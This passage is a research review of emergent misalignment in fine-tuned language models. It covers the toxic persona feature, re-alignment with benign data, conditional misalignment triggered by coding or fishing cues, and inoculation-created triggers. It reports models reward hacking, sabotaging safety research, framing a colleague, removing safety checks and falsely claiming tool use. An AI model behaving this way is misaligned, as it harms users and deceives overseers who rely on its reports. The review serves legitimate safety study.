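Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers asked each model 44 open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers. The *misalignment score* is the share of answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

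The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what had changed inside the model. It breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature became much more active after training on bad data. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed those answers.

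Adding the feature also lowered the model's loss on all the datasets of wrong advice. Training can therefore fit the bad examples partly by strengthening a character that the model learned from its original training text. This also strengthens the character's other habits, which would explain why the damage spreads so far.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated misalignment from narrow fine-tuning in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest ones. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often prevented the misalignment without any repair.

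### Re-alignment with 120 examples

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Its misalignment score was above 10%. They fine-tuned it on correct answers in batches of four. After 35 steps on secure code, the score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to the insecure code, it was 0.5%. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that full repair took 30 steps, or 120 examples of secure code, which is 2% of the number that caused the misalignment.

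The persona feature may explain why this fault is so much easier to repair than most backdoors. Unlike a trigger, the toxic persona affects ordinary answers, and Wang and colleagues found that adding the feature to the original model raised the loss on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Training on benign examples therefore penalizes the persona directly, much as training on balanced data penalizes a shortcut.

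The repair was incomplete, despite the improved scores. Fine-tuning on health advice reduced the activity of the toxic persona, but not to its original level. The resulting model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that data from the original domain reverses more of the effects of the harmful training, while data from another domain mainly suppresses their spread. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours took much longer than 35 steps to fade, and some had not fully disappeared after 180.

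Benign data can even make a model worse. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which scored 7% because it gave a few narrow kinds of harmful answer. Fine-tuning it on some harmless datasets written by people raised the score up to threefold. The additional harmful answers were mostly of the same kinds.

### Repeated cycles and the length of answers

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether re-alignment lasts by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In the initial results, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

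The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to a similar length, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, and a second round of fine-tuning on risky advice made the model misaligned again. The apparent protection had come at least partly from a superficial difference in length between the datasets.

This does not overturn the OpenAI result, which used a different model and different data. But health advice and computer code differ in many ways besides harmfulness, so a quick repair might partly reflect a change in style. A fair test would match the good and bad answers for length and format, then retrain the repaired model on the bad ones.

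### Ten thousand chats and a coding prompt

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether the bad behaviour survives in contexts the usual questions do not cover. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a later model, GPT-4.1, on the insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chats with helpful and harmless answers. They trained three models for each amount.

They tested each model with eight of the original questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the test with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but the prompt now looked a little like the insecure code data.

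Fine-tuning on more chats reduced misaligned answers in both tests. After 10,000 chats, the repaired GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate for the plain questions. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning had a rate of 0% with the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, which is misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the harmful training data.

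A rate of 0.41% is about three answers in 800, and those answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. That would be weak evidence on its own, but the pattern recurred in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1, with a second source of benign data and with other coding cues, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer. In DeepSeek, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after training on about 43,000 chats.

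The absolute rate still matters when deciding whether to use the repair. The repaired model gave three bad answers in 800 under a prompt chosen to bring them out, a large improvement on the model before the repair. The result shows that a clean test does not prove the behavior was removed, but it does not show that benign fine-tuning failed.

### Mixing the good and bad data

Harmful examples in real training data are usually mixed with harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained models on a mix of insecure code and benign chats in a single round. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, including after training on the two datasets in sequence.

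| Model and training | Plain questions | With coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mix | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mix | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mix | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code in the mix | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 chats | near zero | 0.41% |

A small share of benign chats was enough to make answers to plain questions look aligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The coding prompt still produced misaligned answers at a high rate, and reducing the insecure code to 20% barely lowered that rate in GPT-4o.

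Training on the chats afterwards worked far better than mixing them in, even with fewer chats per bad example. The rate under the coding prompt was more than 50 times lower with 10,000 chats after 6,000 bad examples (fewer than two chats per bad example) than with a mix containing 20% insecure code (four per bad example). A likely reason is that training on a mixed dataset keeps reinforcing insecure code in programming contexts until the end. When the chats come last, nothing reinforces it, and it can fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

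Some questions did not follow the average pattern. Under the coding prompt, misalignment on these questions peaked at a middling share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Removing some of the bad data will therefore not necessarily improve every kind of answer.

In a second experiment, the training examples were all recipes, and the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient while the others were safe. When 20% of the training recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the three plain questions that the researchers highlight. When they changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned. The sea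 had become a cue for misbehaviour in general, beyond recipes.

Wang and colleagues had seen a related warning sign in mixtures of insecure and secure code. With 5% insecure code, the misalignment score was still 0%, but the toxic persona was already noticeably more active. Mild misalignment did not appear on their questions until insecure code made up 75% of the data.

### Did the repair create the trigger?

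If a coding prompt brings out bad behaviour only after benign fine-tuning, the benign fine-tuning may have installed a backdoor, or the harmful training may have already tied some of the misbehaviour to code and the benign fine-tuning exposed this link by removing the rest. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can measure the rate of misbehaviour on the same questions with and without the coding prompt, both before and after the benign fine-tuning. The prompt should make little difference beforehand if the benign fine-tuning created the trigger, but should raise the rate both times if the link was already there.

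When benign fine-tuning follows harmful fine-tuning, the evidence suggests that the link between particular contexts and misaligned answers exists before the benign training begins. Dubiński and colleagues report that in the original study by Betley and colleagues, coding cues raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65% before any repair. They suggest that harmful fine-tuning causes both a general shift in behaviour and a tendency tied to particular contexts, and that benign training mainly removes the general shift.

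A rough calculation using odds, the number of misaligned answers for each other answer, suggests that the benign chats may have weakened misalignment on plain questions and on coding prompts about equally. A rate of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 65% is odds of 1.86, so the coding cue multiplied the odds by about 7. After 10,000 chats, the coding prompt multiplied them by about 10, or by about 4 if the rate on plain questions was 0.1%, a figure that Dubiński and colleagues give elsewhere. The two studies used different prompts and the later rates rest on a handful of answers, but the comparison gives no sign that the chats made the cue more powerful.

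The result is different for the mixed data, where the increase from below 0.4% to 22.3% multiplies the odds by at least 70. Mixing seems to have sharpened the distinction between coding and other contexts, probably because the model could fit both kinds of example by behaving differently in each context.

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that training can also create a trigger. They used *inoculation prompting*, which adds a sentence to the harmful training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that training changes the model's general character less. Their data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question asks for a certain format, and the added sentence was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

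Models trained without the sentence claimed to be Hitler in 31% of test answers in that format, and adding the sentence to the test prompt reduced this to zero. Most models trained with the sentence rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the prompt lacked it, but did so in nearly all their answers when it was included. Because the sentence suppressed the persona in models trained without it, the training must have created the link. Some prompts with the opposite meaning, such as one forbidding unexpected characters, also set off the persona in models trained with the sentence.

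The four measurements would still not show how much of the old behaviour remains in the weights. Testing that would require retraining the repaired model on a few examples of insecure code and comparing it with a model fine-tuned only on the benign chats. It would also help to repeat the coding test on a model repaired with secure code, as in the OpenAI experiment. Unlike ordinary chats, secure code provides counterexamples to the fault in the context where the model learned it.

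### Cheating on coding tasks

The insecure code dataset was artificial. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic source of the same problem, reward hacking, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking is earning the reward for a task without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail. Models that learned to do this in Anthropic's coding environments also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

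Safety training then repaired part of the damage. Dubiński and colleagues report that this training, which used chat-like prompts, reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. On tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this *context-dependent misalignment*.

This result is more worrying than a rate of 0.41% under an unusual prompt, since the remaining misbehaviour was frequent and appeared across a whole category of normal use. It also suggests that the misbehaviour remained because the safety training covered conversations better than agentic work.

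The safety training did not necessarily create the divide. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the harmful stage with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only inconsistently. The researchers tested the models right after they had learned to cheat and still found the worst behaviour concentrated in a few tests. One seven-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions like those used by Betley and colleagues.

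Wang and colleagues found a similar divide in OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models had a misalignment score of 0% on the usual 44 questions, but were more likely than honest models to remove safety checks or claim to have used tools they did not have. A gap between chat and agentic tests can therefore exist before anyone attempts a repair, so finding out what safety training contributed would require measuring the gap before and after it.

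### Benign training before the harm

An owner who expects later training to encourage cheating can also prepare the model in advance. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped the model would then learn to cheat without concluding that it was a bad character.

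The model seemed to accept the idea. It described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, models given the documents scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1) than models not given them (0.25 to 0.36). By contrast, inoculation prompting during the harmful training kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

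Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to break the link between cheating and misbehaviour, strengthened it. In a separate test, documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical views did steer the model as intended. Adding a new association may be easier than overriding an old one. In both cases the model appeared to hold the intended belief, so its answers about that belief did not predict how it would respond to further training.

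### Which prompts to test

The conditional results depend on researchers knowing what the harmful data looked like. Dubiński and colleagues could write a coding prompt because they had trained on code, and a fishing prompt because they had trained on fish recipes. A model owner who does not know which examples caused the harm would have to guess, and could easily guess wrong, because some of the phrases that triggered the Hitler persona shared only a few words with the training prompt.

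Prompts chosen this way are also a poor guide to how often the problem would arise in normal use, since few people ask for marital advice as a Python string. The 0.41% could overstate the risk for most users and understate it for programmers, whose requests resemble the harmful data much more closely than the test prompts do.

If a model gives no bad answers in 800 attempts, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 0.4%, even assuming all the answers are independent. A test of that size therefore cannot rule out a fault as rare as the one the coding prompt revealed. Popular models answer far more than 800 questions a day, so even a rate that low would produce many bad answers.

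Dubiński and colleagues used short rounds of supervised fine-tuning, which they describe as a toy setting, and did not test full reinforcement learning. A developer's safety training is longer and more varied, so it might remove more of the fault. In the Anthropic result, which is the closest evidence here on realistic training, how much of the fault remained depended on whether the test resembled the repair data.
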